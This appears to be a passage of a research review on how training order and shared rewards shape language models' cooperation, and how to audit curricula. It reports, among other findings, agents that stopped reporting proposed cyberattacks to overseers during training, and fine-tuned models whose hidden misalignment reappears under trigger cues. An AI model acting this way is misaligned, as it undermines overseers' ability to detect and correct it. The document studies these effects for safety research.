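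The experiment with simulated agents described earlier suggests that it might, since agents that first played zero-sum games earned less in every class of new games. The result may not carry over to language models, because those agents were small neural networks with no other training, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about when cooperation makes sense. A researcher could test a model on a stag hunt before and after zero-sum training, and compare it with a model trained for the same number of steps on single-player puzzles. If only the first model became more cautious, the competitive training would be a more likely cause than better reasoning.

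### When the whole team shares one reward

If rewarding agents individually leads to defection, one might expect a shared reward to produce cooperation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model with a shared reward. One copy of the model acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight other copies, and every copy got the same credit for the team's result. Training covered 147 environments, mostly practical tasks such as writing software, analysing data and doing research.

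The researchers saved checkpoints during training and tested them on social dilemmas. In a public goods game without punishment, the model contributed 49% of its money at step 50, 81% at step 100, and 31% at step 150. Its contributions then partly recovered, to between 50% and 53% over the last 15 steps of the 200-step run.

The level at the final checkpoint was no different from the level at step 50. A researcher who tested only those two checkpoints would have seen no change, and would have concluded that shared rewards make models generous if they had stopped at step 100. All the checkpoints began the game generously, but from step 150 onwards, contributions fell as the game went on. In 71% of these later runs, nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100.

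When players could punish each other, contributions were between 94% and 97% at every checkpoint. Punishment apparently gave the model enough reason to contribute even when it had become less willing to do so voluntarily. But contributions were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have detected a rise in willingness either.

The stag hunt showed a steadier decline. The hunt succeeded only if at least six of the eight agents chose the stag, while any agent that chose a hare was sure of four tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

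As this happened, the agents wrote more about the safety of the guaranteed payoff and the risk that others wouldn't cooperate, but not more about self-interest. In a group of cautious agents, that worry is partly justified. If each of the other seven independently has a 56% chance of choosing the stag, the chance that at least five do so is 34%.

However, the groups did better than that calculation suggests. If all eight agents had chosen independently with the same 56% chance, they would have succeeded in an average of about 0.7 rounds out of three, half the actual number. Agents in the same group must therefore have tended to make the same choice. Perhaps some groups succeeded early and kept succeeding, while others failed in the first round and became more cautious. This would be the kind of lock-in seen when people play coordination games. It fits the reasoning that Zarov and colleagues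 quote, in which agents cite the first round's failure as a reason to choose the hare.

Other tests did not show a steady rise in selfishness. When agents could spend tokens to harm another team, the share they spent this way fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% by step 150, then rose to 10–12% near the end. They kept many of the tokens they no longer spent on harm, and never gave more than 1% to a pool that would have benefited both teams. In a shared fishery, they took close to the sustainable amount at every checkpoint.

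During the practical training tasks, meanwhile, the model became more helpful to its teammates. The share of team runs in which a specialist thought about helping a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%. A possible explanation is that teammates with the same reward have no reason to cheat each other, so the model could learn to help them without learning when to trust someone who might gain by cheating it.

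Agents also changed how they dealt with people outside the team as training progressed. In one scenario, agents could take control away from a human committee, and none did at any checkpoint. But the share of runs with at least one report to an independent inspector fell from 100% at step 50 to at most 7% from step 100 onwards. In a second scenario, the share of runs in which agents reported a proposed cyberattack to the evaluators fell from 77% to zero by the end of training, although the agents still refused to take part. In a third, about a doctored safety report, reporting fell by nearly half and then mostly recovered.

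Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. They didn't test this, and they had no model trained alone on the same tasks for comparison. More reinforcement learning of any kind might have had similar effects. The first checkpoint they tested was at step 50, so the results also don't show how much the model changed before then.

During the run, the training system chose environments more often when the model's scores on them were changing quickly. The researchers also added some environments late and lengthened the time limits. The fall in contributions between steps 100 and 150 could therefore come from a particular set of tasks, from longer tasks or from further training on the shared reward. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to continue training from the step 100 checkpoint with different sets of tasks.

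### Differences between released models

Companies release models after long and mostly unpublished training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 such models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the models differed much less in games of coordination and competition. The rates also changed between generations, in opposite directions at two companies:

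| Models, from oldest to newest | Cooperation rates |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |

These were small, cheap models, so the trends may not hold for a company's best ones. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, close to GPT-4o Mini's rate. Still, a user who switched from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would have got a much less cooperative agent, whatever caused the difference.

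Some other comparisons are less reliable because the models didn't all face the same opponents. The 16 models in the main group, most of them small, played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The nine frontier models played only fixed strategies, once in each combination of game and strategy. If a model reciprocates, how often it cooperates depends on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected.

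If that model always cooperated in the first of ten rounds and then followed those two rates, it would cooperate in about 46% of rounds with partners who cooperated 40% of the time. That is far below its measured 71.5%. The two smaller Claude Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and the paper suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. Different opponents could explain much of the gap between 40% and 71.5%. They can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

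An average cooperation rate can also hide changes between rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2% of its choices overall. It cooperated at least 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth and last, so it seems to have cooperated only while its partner could still retaliate.

The paper finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. It suggests that different methods of alignment training are responsible, but acknowledges that observational data can't establish this. Between two releases, a company may change a model's training text, its size, the human or automated feedback and the reinforcement learning tasks. Any of these could affect cooperation, and companies usually change several at once. The comparison of training stages within seven model families, described in the previous section, comes closer to identifying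 a cause because the stages in each family start from the same base model. But each stage changes both the data and the training method, and nobody has trained one base model on the same data by both methods to see which matters.

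## Does order itself matter in training, and how long do the effects last?

A search of recent preprints found no study that trains a model's weights on the same social games, in the same amounts, in opposite orders. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* varied the order of games, but its models carried only written lessons from one game to the next. Liu and colleagues compared training stages, but all seven model families went through them in the same order. When Tennant and colleagues trained models on both a selfish and a moral reward, the moral reward always came last.

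Researchers have run matched comparisons of training order for other kinds of learning, measuring skills such as solving puzzles or predicting traffic. These can show how order affects training in general, but not how it affects social dispositions, such as whether a model trusts or defects.

### Order with equal exposure

Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, trained small models on 12 artificial tasks whose examples they could sort from easy to hard. Some tasks had several types of difficulty, which gave 33 combinations of task and difficulty type, and they tested each with a small, a medium and a large amount of training. One schedule moved from mostly easy examples to mostly hard ones. A second used the same mixtures in reverse order, so the model saw the same number of examples at each difficulty level. A third kept those totals but used one fixed mixture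 throughout.

Easy-to-hard training beat hard-to-easy training on the hardest examples in 92 of 99 comparisons. It also beat the fixed mixture on those examples, but the fixed mixture did better on easy ones, and their overall averages were similar. Since exposure was equal, the difference must have come from when the models saw each example.

Easy examples may prepare a model for hard ones, but forgetting could also explain this result. The easy-to-hard schedule ended with mostly hard examples, just before the test, so a model that simply forgot older material would also do better on them. The reversed schedule shifted performance towards the easy examples it ended with, as you would expect from forgetting. But Shin and Alvarez-Melis report that it often harmed performance outright, so forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Giving every model the same short stage of mixed examples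 before the test would help to separate the effects of preparation and forgetting.

The effects were also much weaker when Shin and Alvarez-Melis fine-tuned pretrained models on real data, where difficulty is harder to define. That setting is closer to what a developer would do with a language model, so the result of 92 out of 99 probably overstates how much order matters in practice.

Mixing levels of difficulty can work better than training on them in sequence. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 107 million parameters on simple stories about people and objects, then used reinforcement learning to teach it harder ones. In some problems the model had to say where an object had ended up, and in others it had to work out a missing event. With the same total amount of training, the researchers either mixed all levels of difficulty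 or moved from easy to hard in three or six blocks.

The mixture did best overall, three blocks came second and six blocks came last. This held for both kinds of problem, whether they had longer chains of reasoning or more distracting detail. The staged schedules helped with harder problems, but the models did worse elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each change of block harms learning, because new updates can overwrite what the model learned earlier and it needs time to adapt.

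Shin and Alvarez-Melis found no such loss in overall performance, perhaps because their mixtures changed gradually and kept some easy examples for longer. Training collapsed in some of their runs that began and ended with very narrow ranges of difficulty. Finishing one game before starting the next is the most abrupt change possible, so it may produce larger order effects than phasing in the second game.

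Both experiments compare only a few schedules. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, trained models on four tasks in all 24 possible orders. The tasks were to predict where vehicles would go at an urban merge, a highway merge, an intersection and a roundabout. The researchers ran each order three times with each of four training methods, for a total of 288 runs.

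Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in two standard measures: the error on each task just after training on it, and how much that error changed as the model learned later tasks. Between 90% and 99% of this effect came from which task was first, because the task with the least data was too small for a model to learn from scratch. The order of the remaining tasks mattered about as much as random differences between repeated runs.

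Those random differences could be mistaken for effects of task order. Two of the orders differed only in their last two tasks, yet the ranking of the four training methods on one measure was exactly reversed between them, even after averaging three runs. Li and colleagues traced this to chance variation on the first task, which both orders shared.

An experiment with social games could go wrong in the same ways. If a model starts with a game it can't yet play competently, it may learn little about its partners, but it could learn much more from the same game later in the sequence. The researcher would then find a real order effect, but it would come from the model's ability and not from early trust or betrayal.

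### What a model's activations reveal about order

Training order might also leave traces inside a model without changing how it acts. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for such traces by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on facts about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string, so the model couldn't use what it already knew, and split the people into six groups. They trained the model on one group at a time, going through each group's facts five times.

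Afterwards, the researchers gave the model the same short question about each person and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They averaged the activations for each of the six groups. Along one direction in the space of possible activations, the six averages lined up in exactly the order of training.

For each pair of groups, they also trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which group a person belonged to. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They trained it on 80% of the people and tested it on the other 20%, so memorizing individuals wouldn't help. It was more than 90% accurate at telling the first group from the last, where guessing would give 50%. Groups next to each other in the sequence were harder to tell apart.

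The signal mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a group. Training the model on an earlier group again moved that group to the "most recent" end. Extra training on a group pushed it in the same direction, so the signal also depends on how much the model trained on it.

The trace of training order was also hard to erase. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on all six groups mixed together for 30 more passes through the data, and a new probe could still tell the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. In a control model trained on the mixture from the start, the probe did no better than guessing. The mixed training put no pressure on the model to keep the groups apart, but apparently little pressure to merge them either.

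None of this shows that order changed the model's behavior, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to identify which of two stages a name came from, and it was correct about 80% of the time for names left out of the fine-tuning. So a model can learn to use the information, but the researchers don't know whether models do so in normal operation.

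The experiment also compared facts within one model, not the behavior of two models trained in opposite orders. A similar probe might show that a model learned about the prisoner's dilemma before the stag hunt, even if a model trained in the reverse order would cooperate just as often. The result is still a reason to doubt that a final stage of mixed training makes the two models identical.

### How much training does it take to undo earlier training?

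A model's weights don't change until someone trains it again, so it makes sense to measure how long a training effect lasts by how much later training it survives, rather than in days or months as we would for people.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao work this out for a simple learner in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026). In each situation, the agent can either complete its task or follow a conflicting rule of conduct, such as not sharing a private document. In the "human environment", people's judgments determine which action earns a reward. Brennan and colleagues call learning from these rewards "socialization". In the "sandbox", which resembles training with an automatic scorer, only completing the task earns a reward.

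The learner keeps a count for each situation, much like the counting agent described earlier. Suppose people have never rewarded breaking the rule in a particular situation. If the agent has met that situation c times in the human environment and then t times in the sandbox, and started with no preference, it breaks the rule with probability

(1 + t)/(2 + c + t).

This reaches one half when 2(1 + t) = 2 + c + t, which simplifies to t = c. It therefore takes 100 task-only exposures to undo 100 exposures in the human environment, and 1,000 to undo 1,000.

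The first violation comes much sooner. If c is large, the chance of breaking the rule at the j-th sandbox exposure is roughly j/c. Adding these chances over n exposures gives about n²/(2c), so the probability of no violation at all is about

e^(−n²/(2c)).

This falls to one half when n is about 1.2 × √c. A hundred times as much socialization therefore delays the first violation only about tenfold. If 100 copies of the agent run at once and an evaluator checks them all, a violation is more likely than not by the fourth sandbox exposure, even after 1,000 exposures in the human environment.

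A learner that forgets, using the fixed-fraction rule described earlier, has much less protection. Even if endless socialization has brought its probability of breaking the rule down to 0, after t sandbox exposures at a learning rate of λ it is

1 − (1 − λ)ᵗ.

With λ = 0.1, the probability passes one half at the seventh exposure. The formula doesn't include c because extra socialization can't lower the probability below 0 and the learner keeps no record of how much it has had.

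| Memory | Exposures in the human environment | Sandbox exposures until the agent breaks the rule at least half the time | Sandbox exposures until a first violation is more likely than not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgets (λ = 0.1) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgets (λ = 0.1) | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

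Memory preserves bad habits as well as it does good ones. An agent that starts with 100 exposures in the sandbox breaks the rule 99% of the time, and it needs about 100 exposures in the human environment to bring that rate down to 50%.

As in the earlier trust example, order matters a great deal to a learner that forgets, but not to one that gives all its experience equal weight. If a real model shows a large order effect and the later environment has more influence, the effects of its early training may have been fragile.

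These formulas describe learners that find out which action would have earned the reward, whichever action they take. The formulas may therefore understate how long distrust lasts in an agent that learns only from the results of its own choices.

The early violations also depend on assuming that the agent takes each action as often as it expects that action to earn the reward. Brennan and colleagues derive this behavior from a model of evolution in which every copy of an agent faces the same situation, and copies that take the unrewarded action leave no successors. A population that always made the same choice would die out the first time the other choice earned the reward. If copies that refuse a rewarded task still leave half as many successors, the best policy is to follow the rule every time until the estimated chance that breaking it will be rewarded passes one half. An agent with that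 policy wouldn't break the rule until it had met the situation about c times in the sandbox.

A designer can also make good conduct last longer by starting the agent with a strong belief in the rule. If the agent starts with the equivalent of 10,000 observations in favor of the rule, and then gets 100 exposures in the human environment, undoing this takes 10,099 exposures in the sandbox. But if the rule were a mistake, such an agent would be very slow to learn that.

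### Small networks with and without replay

Neural networks don't keep explicit counts, so Brennan and colleagues tested whether they behave like either learner. Their networks were tiny, with two layers of 32 units. The main networks received only two numbers as input, one for how much was at stake in completing the task and one for how much was at stake in following the rule. In 60 of the 144 situations, people never rewarded breaking the rule.

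The networks learned to predict which action would earn the reward, and acted on those predictions. Some trained with replay, meaning they kept training on old observations. After each new observation, every network received four updates, each on a batch of 64 examples. With full replay, the examples came from all observations so far, while without it, all 64 were copies of the newest one.

Brennan and colleagues ran both orders. In one, the networks got 20,000 observations in the human environment and then 3,000 in the sandbox. In the other, they got 2,000 in the sandbox and then 20,000 in the human environment. The table shows how often the networks broke the rule at the end of training, in the 60 situations where people never rewarded doing so.

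| Learner | Sandbox last | Human environment last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting learner | 13% | About 10% |
| Network with full replay | 12% | About 10% |
| Network without replay | At least 99.9% | Below 10% after only about 30 observations |

Order had little effect with full replay but accounted for almost all the difference in results without it. The counting learner's results differed slightly between the two orders because the sandbox phase gave about 21 exposures per situation when it came last and 14 when it came first. The formula gives 14% and 10% for those amounts.

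With full replay, the network's socialization also became harder to undo as it grew. After 14, 139 and 1,389 exposures per situation in the human environment, the network took 15, 129 and 1,197 exposures in the sandbox to break the rule half the time. Without replay, one sandbox exposure per situation was enough in all three cases. Even at a tenth of the learning rate, the networks without replay broke the rule more than 99% of the time within five exposures.

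Replaying only recent experience gave less protection. Brennan and colleagues estimated how quickly each network responded to the sandbox, with higher scores meaning slower responses. The network with full replay scored 154, close to the counting learner's 150. A network that replayed only its last 20,000 observations scored 135, and one that replayed only its last 2,000 scored 8.

However, replay changes what a network trains on as well as helping it remember. At the end of the sandbox phase, 20,000 of the 23,000 stored observations (87%) still came from the human environment. The network with replay was therefore still training mostly on data from its first environment, which rewarded good conduct. If exposure is measured in training steps rather than new observations, the networks with and without replay had very different curricula.

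Another set of networks learned by reinforcement, repeating actions that had earned them a reward. Without replay, the sandbox made them break the rule every time. With full replay, they almost never broke it, before or after the sandbox. These networks tend to settle on the action that earns the reward more often, and in the replayed history, that action was still following the rule. Replay thus preserved what the networks had learned, but what they learned depended on the training method.

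It's hard to say which case a language model resembles. Fine-tuning on new data alone is most like training without replay, but a large model has far more capacity to store separate behaviors and can often distinguish kinds of environment by the prompt. The main networks got the same two inputs in both environments, so they couldn't learn to follow the rule in one and break it in the other.

Brennan and colleagues propose training an open language model in both orders, with and without replay, but they haven't run the experiment. It would test conflicts between a task and a rule rather than trust between players, though the design would need little change to use social games.

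### Does good behavior after retraining mean that the old behavior is gone?

Retraining can change a language model's behavior very quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior becomes harmful in general. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, it gave malicious or unethical answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code.

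Fine-tuning the misaligned model on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in 35 steps of four examples each, and the researchers considered the remainder a single ambiguous case. In their summary, they write that 200 examples are needed to suppress the misalignment fully. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5% after 35 steps.

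The counting learner would have needed thousands of good examples to outweigh 6,000 bad ones. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o had already been trained extensively in good behavior, and the insecure code had masked the effects of that training without erasing them.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for a related explanation in the model's activations. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, responds to morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on bad code may therefore have strengthened a character that the model had already learned to imitate. A few good examples could be enough to weaken that character again, but the model would still be able to imitate it.

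The repair reduced every kind of bad behavior on a wider set of tests, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject seems to have suppressed the general misalignment more than the specific habit that caused it.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a repaired model would misbehave again if a prompt resembled its earlier training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. But when the prompt asked it to answer as a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without this cue.

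The effect is small. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. The clearest failures came from only two of the questions. But the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same cue. The researchers also found the pattern with a different set of harmless examples and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

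The effect was much larger when the good and bad examples were mixed. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time to the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time with the coding cue. For GPT-4.1, the rate with the cue was 31.2%.

The cue doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

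Dubiński and colleagues' results also hint that order matters. When the harmless examples came last, the cue produced far fewer misaligned answers than it did after training on the 20% mixture, even though insecure code made up well over 20% of all the fine-tuning examples. Ending with harmless examples seems to have helped even when the cue was present. But the researchers didn't design these experiments to compare orders with equal exposure.

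Good behavior after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the old behavior has gone. Training on harmless conversations rewards a model for answering well in similar conversations, which it can do either by giving up the bad behavior or by limiting it to prompts that look like code. In both cases the model would pass a test made of ordinary questions, so passing is little evidence of which one happened. Dubiński and colleagues found that retraining reduced misaligned answers even with the cue, but the standard questions made the repair look more complete than it was.

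The same could happen with social games. Suppose a model learns to betray its partners in games with payoff tables, and its developer then trains it to be considerate in conversation. It might be considerate in every new conversation and still defect when it sees a payoff table. Training it to cooperate in the original games would address the habit more directly, as training on secure code did for the model that had learned to write insecure code.

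## How can a curriculum be audited for these effects?

An audit would test whether the order of a model's training environments changed how it treats others, and whether the change lasted. Researchers have tried most parts of such an audit, but separately and usually for other purposes.

| Step | What researchers have tried | What is still a proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Record every environment | Papers describe the games they use | A full log of a large model's training |
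| 2. Give every checkpoint the same probe games | Zarov and colleagues did this with copies of the model as partners | Using scripted partners and recording beliefs separately |
| 3. Train comparison models with no exposure, a reversed order and an even mixture | Shin and Alvarez-Melis compared reversed and mixed training for skills | Doing the same with social games |
| 4. Change one possible carrier at a time | Separate studies changed labels, used neutral lessons or cleared memory | Running all three tests on one trained model |
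| 5. Train on something unrelated, then repeat the probes | Dubiński and colleagues did something similar for harmful answers | Measuring how fast trust or distrust fades |

### Recording the curriculum

For each environment, the record should list the payoffs, equilibria, continuation probability, partners, action names, reward, amount of training and position in the sequence.

An audit should record a game's payoffs separately from the rewards used in training, because the same game can teach defection or cooperation depending on what training reinforces. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) separates the two in 20 simulated environments where agents have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. A researcher can leave a game's payoffs unchanged and reward each agent for its own payoff, for its own plus a share of its partners', or for the group's average.

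The record should include both the continuation probability stated in the prompt and when games actually ended in training. If the prompt gives a 90% chance of another round but every game stops after round ten, a model may learn to defect in round ten, and a record listing only the 90% wouldn't explain why.

The record also has to be a log of the environments the model was actually trained in, because a plan may not be enough to reconstruct them. If an adaptive rule picks environments based on the model's scores, as in Zarov and colleagues' experiment, two runs can include different amounts of each game. To compare orders fairly, a researcher would have to save the schedule from one run and replay the same environments in a different order, with the adaptive rule switched off.

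### Probing each checkpoint

At each checkpoint, the auditor copies the model, has the copy play the probe games and then deletes it, so the probes don't become part of the training. Experimenters can't do this with people, so Arechar and colleagues couldn't rule out that the first dictator game had lowered giving in the second. Checkpoints should also be close together, since contributions in Zarov and colleagues' public goods game rose and fell again within 100 training steps.

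The partners should be scripts, such as one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that plays tit for tat. If copies of the model play each other instead, small differences between checkpoints can grow during the game.

The auditor should also ask a separate copy of the model how likely its partner is to cooperate, so that the question can't affect the move. In the stag hunt with T = 15, cooperating is the better choice when that probability is above 2/3. Defecting at a stated probability of 40% is consistent with a pessimistic belief. If the model defects at a stated 90%, the auditor should look for a habit or a preference, because pessimism doesn't explain the move. Engl and colleagues separated beliefs from preferences in people in a similar way. With a language model, there is the added concern that the stated probability may have little to do with what produced the move.

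Three existing sets of environments could supply probes, though their designers built them for other purposes.

*CoopEval* tests six models in a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. Models play each game either once or under an arrangement that can support cooperation, such as repeating the game with a 0.8 probability of continuing after each round. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in the one-shot games and 0.59 in the repeated ones. Apart from the older GPT-4o, they almost always defected in the one-shot games, so those games could hardly show that training had made a model less cooperative. The repeated games could show a change in either direction. However, the prompts tell every model to maximise its own points, so the results may not show how a model behaves without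 that instruction. The partners are also other language models, so the auditor would have to keep the same versions throughout.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a contest run in Concordia, a text-based simulator in which agents talk to each other and a game master decides what happens. The contest's five settings include haggling over fruit, organising a strike and forming an alliance between two villages. In "visitor" mode, the tested agent joins a group of mostly unfamiliar agents, while in "resident" mode its own copies are the majority. Visitor mode is better for measuring a disposition, and comparing the two modes would show how much copies reinforce each other's behaviour.

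All 25 teams in the contest wrote code around the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. An auditor would instead hold the code fixed and swap in different checkpoints. Smith and colleagues found that the best agents differed from a simple baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, so a checkpoint could score higher by becoming more persuasive without becoming more trusting. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final, unseen ones, which is a good reason to keep some probes out of development.

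One of Pant and Yu's environments, RecoveryRace, begins after one partner has let the other down. The two agents have 150 steps to bring trust back to 90% of its maximum, and trust falls three times as fast after a bad action as it rises after a good one. RecoveryRace could show whether a model trained on betrayal can still repair a relationship. But "trust" is a number the software calculates from the agents' actions, so a model could raise it without expecting anything good from its partner. The actions are also numbers, so language models would need a text version.

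### What medicine has learned about reversing the order

Each patient in a crossover trial takes both treatments, in one order or the other, and serves as their own control. The trial can therefore match the precision of a trial with separate groups while using half as many patients or fewer.

The difficulty is carryover. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* how it distorts the result. Suppose treatment A's true advantage over treatment B is τ. In the first period, comparing the two groups gives τ on average. In the second period it gives τ + δ, where δ is the difference between what B leaves behind for A and what A leaves behind for B. Averaging the two periods gives

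τ + δ/2.

*Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* illustrates the method with ten patients. A scores 8.4 points higher than B in the first period and 9.0 points higher in the second, for an average of 8.7. If carryover caused the entire 0.6-point difference between the periods, the average is 0.3 points too high.

The average over both orders is correct if the two treatments have equal carryover effects. But *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) warns that this assumption is often too optimistic and that nobody can verify it in advance. It seems especially doubtful for social games, where bad experiences may affect people more than good ones.

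Testing for carryover doesn't solve the problem, because the test is weak. Liu and Zhang used data from a survey experiment in which 453 people said how much they supported spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". The wording changed the answers by about 0.28 points on a three-point scale. Liu and Zhang then subtracted 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who saw the questions in one of the two orders. This created an artificial carryover effect almost three quarters as large as the wording effect, but the standard test didn't detect it. They recommend that researchers explain why they expect carryover to be equal in both orders, and calculate how large a difference would overturn the conclusion.

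An auditor is trying to measure carryover, so the weakness of the test for it is a more serious problem in an audit than in a drug trial. A non-significant result is poor evidence that order doesn't matter. The auditor should report a confidence interval, which shows how large an effect is still consistent with the data.

A crossover trial also doesn't work when the first treatment changes patients permanently, as a vaccine does. Training poses a similar problem because its effects stay in the model's weights. The auditor can avoid this by copying the model before training starts and training each copy on the games in a different order. The auditor can also leave one copy untrained on either game, to check whether the games changed anything, and train another on an even mixture of both, with the same total amount of each, to compare each order with no order.

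### More than two environments

Three environments have six possible orders, and four have 24. A Latin square is a smaller set of orders in which each environment appears once in every position. But it doesn't ensure that each environment follows every other one equally often. *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research in Counter-Strike*, a study of esports players, used a Latin square for six categories of game settings, with each group starting one place further along the same cycle. Category 2 therefore comes immediately after category 1 in five of the six groups, but never immediately before it. The study combined the square with three other controls for order.

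A balanced square avoids this problem. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives one for four treatments:

ABCD, BDAC, CADB, DCBA.

In a balanced Latin square, each treatment comes immediately after every other treatment exactly once. One square isn't enough for an odd number of treatments, so *Symptomatic Treatment of Vascular Cognitive Impairment (STREAM-VCI)*, a drug trial, used a pair. With three environments, the pair contains all six possible orders, so the design doesn't reduce the number of orders to test.

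Balanced squares suit evaluation series better than they suit audits of training. Suppose copies of a model take four tests in the four orders above, and each copy keeps its memory between tests. Each test then follows every other test equally often, and no test has an unfair position on average. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* used the same type of design when asking people to rate sentences. But the average can differ from every score the model actually gets. If a model scores 60 on a trust test that it takes first and 40 when the test follows a series of betrayals, reporting only the average of 50 would hide the difference, which is the most interesting result. The auditor should therefore also report the scores by position. None of this is necessary when an evaluator can clear the model's memory between tests.

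In training, the four orders aren't enough to identify what caused a difference. Each environment comes first in only one of them, so the effect of starting with A can't be separated from the effect of the whole sequence ABCD. This matters because Li and colleagues trained driving models in all 24 orders and found that almost all of the order effect came from which task was first. The square also balances only which environment comes immediately before each one. Penn State notes that designers usually assume treatments further back have negligible effects. That assumption is hard to justify for a model whose weights keep a trace of everything it trained on.

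### How many training runs would it take?

The groups with fixed and random orders in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* differed by 28 tokens, and payoffs within each group had a standard deviation of about 40. Suppose an auditor expects the same figures when comparing two orders of training. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each order needs

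n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 40²/28² ≈ 32

independent runs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the true effect is half as large, each order needs about 128.

Three environments can be arranged in six orders, so 32 runs per order makes 192 runs. That isn't enough to compare every order with every other, because making 15 comparisons raises the chance of at least one false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level by 15 to correct for this raises the requirement to about 58 runs per order, or about 350 in total.

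An auditor who chooses one question in advance can train far fewer models. The dilemma comes before the stag hunt in three of the six orders and after it in the other three. To test only whether that matters, an auditor can train 11 models in each order, 66 in total, and compare the 33 trained on the dilemma before the stag hunt with the other 33. This works if the effect is about the same wherever the third environment comes.

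The auditor has to count each training run, rather than each game, as one independent observation. A thousand probe games with one model show precisely how that model behaves, but not whether another model trained on the same curriculum would behave the same way. Random differences early in training could have made this model unusually wary, which would affect all thousand games. Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment had a similar problem because people in the same session had influenced each other.

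More probe games per run help up to a point. Suppose half of the variance of 1,600 (40²) comes from luck within a single game, and the other half from lasting differences between runs. Averaging 20 games per run lowers the variance to 800 + 800/20 = 840, so each order needs about 17 runs instead of 32. No number of games per run could reduce this below 16.

The 28 and the 40 are only a guide, because they come from models that read lessons in their prompts. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for models trained on social games in different orders, so a pilot study would first have to measure the spread between runs.

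The cost of comparing training orders grows quickly with model size. If one training stage costs $100,000, comparing two orders with 32 runs each costs $6.4 million. Repeating a leading model's full training 64 times is prohibitively expensive.

### Cheaper substitutes

Auditors can substitute small models, which are more practical to train repeatedly. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in 20 environments with three kinds of reward, repeating each combination seven times, for a total of 6,720 runs. Their whole study cost $10,500 in computing, so each run cost less than $2. Shin and Alvarez-Melis were able to do ten runs per condition because most of their models were small enough to train from scratch.

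But the effect of order in a small model may be larger than in a large one, or even in the opposite direction. Shin and Alvarez-Melis found much weaker effects of order when they fine-tuned pretrained models on real data. Small models can help an auditor choose which orders to test, but they can't show that a large model is unaffected.

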